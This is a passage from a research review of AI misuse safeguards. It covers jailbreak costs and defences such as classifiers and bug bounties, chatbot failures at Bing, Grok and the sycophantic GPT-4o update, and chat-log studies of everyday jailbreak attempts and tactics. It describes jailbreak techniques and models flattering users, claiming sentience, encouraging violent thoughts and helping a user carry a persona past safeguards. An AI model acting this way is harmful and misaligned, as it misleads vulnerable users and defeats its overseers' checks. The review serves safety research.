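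One OpenAI experiment measured the protection from the blocking systems around a model separately from the model's own. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed one or two dollars per hour, the search cost roughly a million dollars, far more than any of the prices FAR.AI gives for an attacker. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of tasks involving software vulnerabilities. With the blocking systems off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With them on, the rate fell to 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the defences. The blocking systems therefore supplied nearly all the protection on these tasks. The zero applies only to this one jailbreak, which OpenAI already had when it strengthened the defences.

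The trained refusals were the weaker part of Sol's defences in cyber more generally. Sol refused 59% of the requests in OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. OpenAI also says Astra resists jailbreaks better over long tasks. So trained refusals can still improve a good deal, but even at 91.5%, the other layers have to catch about one jailbreak attempt in twelve.

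### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known experiment on adding a filter to a model is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers listed kinds of permitted content, such as ordinary chemistry, and forbidden content, such as the production of chemical weapons. They had a language model write many examples of each and used these to train two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the chatbot.

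The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a model. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic, about one harmless conversation in 260, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The low success rate comes from automated attacks, and Li and colleagues had shown with other defences that such tests can make a system look much stronger than it is against human attackers.

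Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack an early version of the system, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single technique. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But that version blocked far too many harmless requests to be a usable product, which made the challenge harder. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight questions, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

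The contest's 3,700 hours is the total for all participants, including those who failed, so it overstates the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Participants averaged about 11 hours each, and the person who succeeded spent only a small part of the total. AISI's seven hours is the time a specialist took, which is more relevant to a determined attacker. The contest is better evidence about casual adversaries, since nearly all of the several hundred volunteers failed, and many of them were presumably keener than the average misuser.

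Anthropic deployed such classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added layered defences to its ChatGPT Agent in July. Timm and colleagues think the strength of both companies' models in 2026 comes from more than a year of repairs to these systems.

The weaknesses that attackers found shaped the next version. Some attackers had split a harmful request into pieces that each looked innocent, or had got the model to answer in disguised terms, so that neither the question nor the answer seemed dangerous alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. Running this classifier on everything would take a lot of compute, so a much lighter check, based on the model's internal activity, came first and sent only suspicious conversations on to the full classifier. This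 used a fortieth of the compute that running the full classifier on everything would have needed. The overhead fell to about 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

The new system blocked 0.05% of ordinary conversations. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. By these figures, Anthropic had improved security, cost and convenience at once, which rarely happens when a company only adjusts how strict a filter is. But the classifiers mainly guarded against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and few people ask about those in dangerous detail. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things, and for Fable 5 Anthropic accepted far more blocking of harmless work. OpenAI made a similar choice. Its cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as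 those for earlier models, and users blocked by mistake can retry with a weaker model.

### Who hears about a jailbreak

All these defences depend on repairs, and a company can repair only the weaknesses it knows about. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any definite route for reporting a jailbreak. Both run bug bounties that pay people for finding weaknesses related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A researcher must apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept the company's grading of the result. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

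Anyone can submit a report to Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing such an agreement. They can publish the report after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, but Anthropic does not pay for it.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that a reporting programme is the wrong tool because jailbreaks need several kinds of long-term work, and it asks users to flag bad answers within the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak technique. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic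 reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in whether jailbreaks are kept secret, because they find them and want credit. But confidentiality agreements also limit how much outsiders can learn from a company's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, since a participant who knew otherwise might not be allowed to say so. The same agreements may prevent a researcher from warning a second company that the technique works on its model too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent body receive reports, grade them by a public standard and tell every affected company, with publication after a fixed period. Software security has worked roughly this way since 1988.

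Some secrecy is hard to avoid because a working jailbreak is dangerous until the company has blocked it. FAR.AI removed details from its public report and sent the full version to the developers first.

### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In FAR.AI's test, none of 1,500 combinations had broken Anthropic's flagship, and the company's service had stopped every plain request before it reached the model. Yet Anthropic did not consider its filters good enough for the models it planned to release next. An attacker gains much more from the same hours of expert work when the model can carry out an attack by itself.

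## Harmful outputs met by people who were not looking for them

Very few people who use chatbots are attacking them. Narayanan and colleagues thought that RLHF had largely solved the problem of accidental harm to everyone else, mainly the harm from chatbots repeating bigotry in their training data. Since 2023, companies have published some figures, and several products have failed in public without anyone jailbreaking them. This evidence supports the claim fairly well when the harm is bigotry, but poorly when it comes from chatbots flattering their users.

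### Bigotry before and after human feedback

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) measured how often five language models, none trained with human feedback, wrote something toxic when given the start of a text to complete. Even when the opening was harmless, every model had a chance of around 50% or more of producing at least one toxic completion in 25 tries. If the tries were independent, at least 2.7% of completions were toxic on average. One of the models, trained only on Wikipedia, did about as badly as the others.

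A year later, in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence about two Muslims walking into a place, and the completions typically described violence. The same association appeared when GPT-3 wrote stories and completed analogies, and it was severe even compared with the model's biases about other religious groups.

OpenAI's InstructGPT was supposed to improve on this. Ouyang and colleagues found that it wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but was no better without that request. Human raters confirmed both results. InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes. The least toxic model in the comparison was trained only to imitate answers by OpenAI's contractors, without reinforcement learning, but raters liked its answers least.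 InstructGPT improved more on truthfulness. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the test about Muslims on newer models in a preregistered study. InstructGPT wrote few violent completions and showed only a weak bias. But when the prompt used common names associated with each religion instead of naming the religion, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's with either kind of prompt. Training had apparently suppressed the best-known form of the stereotype without removing the underlying association, and later development undid some of the gain.

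None of this shows that the problem is "very substantially solved", and Narayanan and colleagues relied more on ChatGPT's commercial success after the failure of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing that Meta withdrew after three days. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Galactica's critics complained mostly about authoritative-sounding nonsense, and ChatGPT wrote plenty of that too. But Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where invented facts are least forgivable. ChatGPT's success is evidence that the public would tolerate its mistakes, but it doesn't show how many of them did harm.

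### Two chatbots that copied the tone around them

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Within about a week, Willison (2023) wrote in *Bing* that the chatbot might be one of the most hilariously inappropriate uses of AI so far. The headline quoted one of its replies, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot also couldn't answer basic questions about the current year and got financial calculations wrong.

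Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. The company added that this took a lot of prompting, so most users wouldn't run into it. TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’* reported that Microsoft then limited everyone to five turns per session and 50 per day.

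Some of those users were certainly provoking Bing. Microsoft mentioned two-hour sessions and thanked people for testing the limits. But if a chatbot mirrors the user's tone, someone who is merely annoyed by a wrong answer can get a hostile reply without trying to get past its safeguards. It is harder to say whether training was at fault. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4, which it had spent months customising before OpenAI released the model to the public. Microsoft did not mention human feedback when it explained the hostile replies, and its cap on session length changed the product, not the model's training.

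More than two years later, Grok failed in a similar way. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), replies to people publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the posts to an update on the night of 7 July that brought back outdated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the update led Grok to mirror the tone and context of users' posts, including extremist ones.

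xAI's account and Musk's remarks point to different causes:

- xAI said that the faulty code had nothing to do with Grok's core language model, according to NDTV.
- Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts part of the blame on people who baited it.
- On 12 July, the day of the apology, Musk wrote of having spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt. There was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative (2025) quotes the post.

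They could all be partly right. An instruction to match the tone of a post should not be enough to make a chatbot praise Hitler, so Grok's training against such output was presumably weak to begin with, and the instruction exposed the weakness. In that case, RLHF did not cause the posts but failed to prevent them, even though preventing bigotry is what it is reputed to do best.

Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls an earlier case of users doing this to a chatbot. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016, and people baited it into praising Hitler in less than 24 hours. In May 2025, Grok also repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. On a public network, one person who baits a chatbot can show the result to thousands of readers who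 typed nothing and would never have asked for it.

### The update that flattered people

The clearest case of training causing accidental harm is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI said that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

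Users did not have to provoke this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a new reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift worse. That was an early assessment of several changes made at once, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates their effects.

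OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem, partly because its safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and no test that could block the launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, real users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had used its users' approval both to train the model and to check it, so the check was unlikely to catch an error that came from training on approval.

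A small bias among raters can grow during training. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and the reference model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so the reward model scores the agreeing answer one point higher. Under the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, if β, the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, is 1, the trained model agrees 54% of the time. If β is 0.5, it agrees 76% of the time. A lower β makes refusals more dependable when raters reward them, but it also increases flattery if raters reward that.

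*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this route from people's comparisons, through a biased reward model, to a more agreeable chatbot. It proposes a change to training that keeps the model from becoming more likely to agree with the user's stance, while keeping it as close as possible to the model ordinary training would have produced. It describes earlier evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational. GPT-4o fits the theory well, but it is a single case with several possible causes.

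There is better evidence that users approve of answers that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer site, using a tool that rates conversations without showing them to the researchers. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to Claude. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had the potential to severely distort a user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude emphatically confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution or claims to a grand spiritual identity.

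In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe received more thumbs-up than the baseline. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the more harmful one. They acknowledge that people may simply like to defer to someone else's judgment. They also measured only the potential for harm and could seldom see what happened next, although some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and said they regretted it, one of the phrases being "it wasn't me".

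The flagged share of rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have been sending feedback, or people may have come to trust the AI more.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on

Bing's trouble came in long sessions, and OpenAI described a more serious version of the same weakness in August 2025, the month the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. The model might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates its training many messages later. OpenAI added that its classifiers had sometimes let through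 material they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was.

The company did not explain why the training degrades. One possible reason comes from the theory of Wolf and colleagues, in which every sentence typical of a badly behaved writer makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. They had in mind an attacker who picks such sentences on purpose, but a person developing a delusion may sincerely write hundreds of them.

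In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied such conversations using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled every message, and its labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

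Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience occurred much more often in longer conversations. Safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, or such messages may keep people talking, but the logs don't show which. The study also can't show how common any of this is, because it drew many participants from a support group and excluded logs without signs of delusion.

One of these users asked the chatbot to write a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the text into one new conversation after another. On its own that would count as a jailbreak, but the chatbot had written the text and told the user that the text had caused "emergent behavior". An ordinary user can become a sort of attacker without wanting anything they would recognise as harmful.

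### How many people are at risk

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how often people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
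| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15% is around 1.2 million people a week. These are counts of people who may need care, not of bad answers. Many would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot, and some may have got good help from it.

The figures could also change a great deal if the detector were slightly stricter or looser, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a detector finds every one of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. About half of the flagged messages would then be false alarms.

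OpenAI said a new version of GPT-5 gave fewer answers that fell short of its standards in real conversations. It reported drops of 65% for severe mental health symptoms, an estimated 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not say how common such answers had been before, so outsiders can't work out how many remained. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the new version met the standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Clinicians who graded answers for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

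OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. If the estimate is right, the weakness OpenAI had admitted two months earlier had shrunk considerably.

### Failure rates in real conversations

OpenAI published a more direct measurement in June 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 700,000 conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 over two weeks in March 2026 and used an older model, GPT-5, to grade the last answer in each. The table gives some of the results.

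| What the grader looked for | Per 100,000 answers | Roughly one answer in |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning indicates is not | 322.3 | 310 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 910 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 1,600 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 2,600 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 32.1 | 3,100 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 6,300 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 19,000 |
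| Unsafe help involving self-harm | 3.7 | 27,000 |

The grader did not separate answers that users wanted from answers that surprised them. The entry for violent wrongdoing is defined to include only requests the model complied with, and much of the harassment may be insults that users asked for. Users therefore probably encountered these kinds of harm by accident less often than the table suggests. This correction matters less for flattery and invented facts, since few people ask a chatbot to mislead them.

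Harassment and hate together make up about 0.1% of answers, while at least 2.7% of completions from the models of 2020 were toxic. The prompts and definitions of harm differ too much for an exact comparison, but the improvement is almost certainly large. RLHF isn't responsible for all of it, because the training methods have changed several times since and the product has other safeguards. Still, Narayanan and colleagues seem right about the kind of harm they had in mind.

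Progress has not been steady. GPT-5 produced hateful content at a rate of 11.4 per 100,000 answers, GPT-5.1 at 38.0, GPT-5.2 at 17.8 and GPT-5.4 at 39.0. Encouragement of emotional dependence rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. However, rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, so some of the changes may reflect what people asked about or adjustments OpenAI made to the system prompt.

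For any of these categories, dividing the rate by the share of messages from October 2025 would not show how often a person in distress gets a bad answer. The two sets of figures come from different models, months and definitions, and a chatbot can also encourage dependence in someone who had shown no sign of it. The division would give about 7% for self-harm, but more than 100% for emotional reliance, since 30 messages per 100,000 showed signs of attachment and 32.1 answers per 100,000 encouraged dependence.

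The study's main purpose was to predict such rates before a model's release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next answer, and counted the failures. They compared this method with OpenAI's usual test on challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Across several releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the challenging prompts did so in only 7, which is about the number expected by chance.

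On the challenging prompts about help with violent wrongdoing, for example, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers 2.9% of the time, up from 2.1% for GPT-5.2, but in real conversations the rate fell by more than a third. A company can't use a test made of hard cases to find out what its ordinary users will see, and a test of jailbreaks is probably even less useful for this.

The simulations also made errors. They forecast 10.6 cases of encouraged dependence per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, a third of the real rate. OpenAI registered its forecasts publicly before anyone on the team had looked at the results, and it later corrected two mistakes even though both corrections made its method look worse. That makes the forecasts more trustworthy than most company figures. But the study covered only the versions of GPT-5 that reason before they answer, and only users who let OpenAI train on their chats. It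 left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which someone ashamed of a conversation might well choose.

### Harm that people approve of

An ordinary user is very unlikely to receive instructions for a weapon by accident, since someone has to ask for them. FAR.AI's tests with plain requests showed that even people who ask outright seldom get them from the best-defended products. Ordinary users do encounter flattery, invented facts, bad advice and agreement with beliefs that a friend would question. These come in response to innocent messages, so there is no forbidden request for a model to refuse.

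Human approval works well as a training signal against overtly dangerous instructions. A rater who reads instructions for a bomb can see that they are dangerous and mark them down. But a lonely or frightened person may give a thumbs-up to an answer that says they were right all along. Any harm comes later, outside the conversation, where no reward model can score it. RLHF can therefore make dangerous instructions rare and this kind of validation more common in the same model.

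A company can recruit people who are better judges of its model's answers than its users are. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its October 2025 update, some of whom wrote ideal answers or rated the safety of the model's actual answers. Written rules help only if the training enforces them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

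More recent models may do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including severe cases where the user asks for nothing explicitly harmful and the danger lies in the wider context. Those are the right cases to test, but they are hard cases too, so the comparison doesn't show how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

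People outside the companies have little data on how often users get harmful outputs they weren't looking for. News reports don't show how often this happens, because the replies from Bing and Grok spread for being outrageous and nobody reports the conversations in which nothing happened. Flattery is underreported, since people who enjoy being told they are right have no reason to complain. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), two OpenAI researchers tested a public substitute for the company's private logs. They had recent models write new answers to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The resulting failure rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average, but were far less accurate for failures tied to agentic work, such as lying about tool use.

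An outside researcher could therefore roughly check a company's figures for ordinary chat. But about two thirds of the WildChat sample consisted of conversations with only one or two user messages, and OpenAI says its safeguards work best in short exchanges. *DelusionEval* (2026) likewise criticizes general collections of chat logs for missing the long conversations that vulnerable people have.

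## What large collections of chat logs show about jailbreak attempts

Chat logs can show what jailbreaks people try on their own, where they get their methods and what they want, whereas paid testing and prize contests show what people can do when invited to attack a model. Most of the public evidence comes from two websites that offered free chatbots in 2023, so it describes models that are long out of date. AI companies have far better logs but publish little about the jailbreak attempts in them.

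### Prompts copied from the internet

WildChat's volunteers used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for free on a public web page, without an account, and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. The early draft by Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *(InThe)WildChat*, covers 652,139 conversations from April to November 2023. Its abstract reports that most of the potentially unsafe use came from people trying to jailbreak the model with prompts they had found online, and that these prompts worked more than 70% of the time. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) extended the collection to about a million conversations, ending in April 2024, and dropped both claims from the abstract.

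Zhao and colleagues selected the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts and counted a use as successful if either of two automatic toxicity detectors flagged the answer. Only the least used of the seven worked more than 70% of the time. The best known, "Do Anything Now", which tells the chatbot to play a character without rules, worked 15.8% of the time. Weighted by use, the seven prompts succeeded about 52% of the time.

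People used these prompts 9,845 times, in at most 1.5% of the draft's conversations. The detectors flagged about 178,000 user messages, or 10.8% of the total, so the pasted prompts could make up at most 5.5% of flagged messages. Jailbreak prompts certainly contributed more than that, because others were in circulation and one pasted prompt can open a long conversation full of flagged messages. But their contribution would have to be about nine times as large to account for most flagged messages.

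People also seem to return to prompts that work. "Do Anything Now" had the most users, 531 counted by IP address, but they used it only about four times each. The most frequently used prompt had 211 users, who used it 18 times each on average, and it succeeded 62% of the time.

Most people who tried jailbreaks in WildChat wanted erotica. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the two detectors used, classed as sexual 88.5% of the user messages it flagged. A successful jailbreak in WildChat therefore usually produced an obscene story, and the success rates are weak evidence of how easily someone could have got help with a weapon.

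### The same prompts on different models

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations from about 210,000 internet addresses. The researchers collected them between April and August 2023 on a website where visitors could chat with any of 25 models or compare two side by side. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 of the conversations, or 5.4%, most often for sexual content. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the tool flagged anything the user wrote, and as a success if it flagged anything the model wrote.

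| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Successes per 100 attempts | Success rate on the same 50 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 95 | not tested |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 85 | 66% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 69 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 54 | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 30 | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 23 | 18% |
| Llama 2 chat | 29,971 | 831 | 6 | 16% |

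The success rates in the logs depend on both the model and what its users wrote. To compare models fairly, Zheng and colleagues tested six models on the same 50 jailbreak conversations from the logs. GPT-4 had looked much safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the logs, but the two did equally badly on identical prompts. Vicuna and Alpaca, open models without safety training of their own, did worst in both comparisons.

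Almost 23% of the conversations with Vicuna-33B count as jailbreak attempts, compared with about 3% for a smaller Vicuna model. Users who wanted erotica may have noticed that Vicuna-33B hardly ever refused and kept using it. Scripts may also have submitted some of the messages in bulk, since Zheng and colleagues found groups of messages that were nearly identical.

"Attempt" is also a broad term here, because it requires no trick. An obscene message counts as an attempt, while a polite request for something dangerous may not. The moderation tool also missed many openly toxic messages. On a small test set built around messages that its previous version had failed to flag, the updated tool had an F1 score of 0.36 out of a maximum of 1. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms.

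Visitors to a site for comparing chatbots are not typical users either. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes their conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models and tend to put adversarial and explicit prompts first. The choice of website can greatly change the apparent rate of misuse. According to Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. The rates differ nearly fortyfold, though both datasets contain real conversations with the same company's models. People who want something embarrassing have good reason to prefer a site that doesn't ask who they are, and people who post a conversation publicly will usually pick a presentable one.

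### The people who write jailbreak prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, looked for the people who write the jailbreak prompts that others paste. They searched Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, and gathered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from the labels users had given them. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

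Only 803 accounts had shared a jailbreak prompt, and 79% of those had done so just once. A core of 28 accounts shared an average of nine prompts each over more than 100 days. The most prolific user refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days, and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models. So the methods that Shen and colleagues could find came from several hundred mostly casual hobbyists. There were certainly others in private groups. Members of one Discord community asked each other not to post its prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and those prompts took more than three months to reach other platforms.

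The researchers sorted the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members, and these lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and involved about 24 accounts each.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the larger families with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules appeared to forbid. The prompts got answers 69% of the time from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 67% from the June version and 10% from the November version. One prompt that worked at least 95% of the time on early versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been online for more than 240 days. It may not have worked throughout that time, but the March and June results suggest that popular prompts kept working for months.

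With jailbreak prompts, GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the questions, but it answered 41% even without them. Many of the questions it answered without a jailbreak concerned legal advice, financial advice or political campaigning, which OpenAI's rules restricted but the model had evidently not learned to refuse. The jailbreaks made much more difference on questions about illegal activity, raising the share answered from 5% to 52%.

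After the sudden drop in November, GPT-3.5 refused even to do a simple sum when the question came with one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts. It was brittle, because small changes to the wording brought the most effective prompt's success rate from 48% back up to 86%, and three less popular prompts still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

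A company's fixes can stop a casual adversary who only copies and pastes jailbreak prompts, but they are much less effective against someone who can adapt a prompt. Copying can still work in 2026 if a company doesn't make those fixes, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By late 2023, websites had become the main source of new jailbreak prompts, and people there were packaging a prompt and a model together as a ready-made service, so some users didn't have to copy anything.

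### Tactics from people nobody asked to attack

Forums show only the jailbreaks that people thought worth sharing. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searches for others in the chat logs of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers started with single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the answer. They gave each prompt to a small model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these, named 35 tactics, and had GPT-4 search all 16,854 for those tactics and new ones. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances of tactics, about six per prompt, which fell into 5,688 distinct groups.

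Some of these tactics, such as wrapping the harmful request in humour, had not appeared in earlier catalogues. The variety is impressive for people who weren't told to attack anything, though it comes partly from the size of the sample. A set of 666 shared jailbreak prompts, 25 times smaller, yielded 510 groups. GPT-4, which was asked to find tactics in each prompt, may also have identified some that weren't there. For example, it could label a request for an explicit story as "fictional framing" when the user simply wanted a story.

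The way the prompts were selected limits what the collection can show about how often people attempt jailbreaks. The filter discarded prompts that failed against a weak model, and the search excluded longer conversations. The remaining prompts came from 0.8% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but the actual share of jailbreak attempts could be higher or lower.

The researchers used these tactics to build a more serious attack. They had a language model combine a few tactics at a time, and the resulting prompts succeeded on 80% of 159 harmful requests against GPT-4, about the same as a leading automated method of the time. Their method was much better at finding several different ways to succeed on the same request. FAR.AI's 2026 toolkit works on a similar principle. A trick that fails for an ordinary user against a well-defended model may still be useful to someone who can test thousands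 of combinations.

### Whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary messages

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) tested whether jailbreak attempts look more elaborate than ordinary requests, as one might expect if defeating a chatbot took unusual skill. It covered 2,224,629 conversations, nearly 90% of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The rest included ShareGPT and two sets from attack contests at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

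Researchers sorted the conversations by toxicity score. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model had written something toxic (36,288 conversations), and as an unsuccessful one if only the user had (73,941). They classed the rest as normal. By this method, about 5% of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

For the detailed analysis, Creo and colleagues drew a sample of 103,981 conversations, with roughly equal numbers from each collection and type as far as the data allowed. They measured the users' messages in 12 ways, including length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and how far a compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive writing shrinks more. They also used a small language model to estimate how predictable the wording was, and counted the people and things each message mentions to estimate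 how much a reader must keep in mind.

With more than 250,000 user messages, even trivial differences would be statistically significant, so the researchers looked at the size of the differences instead. They used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

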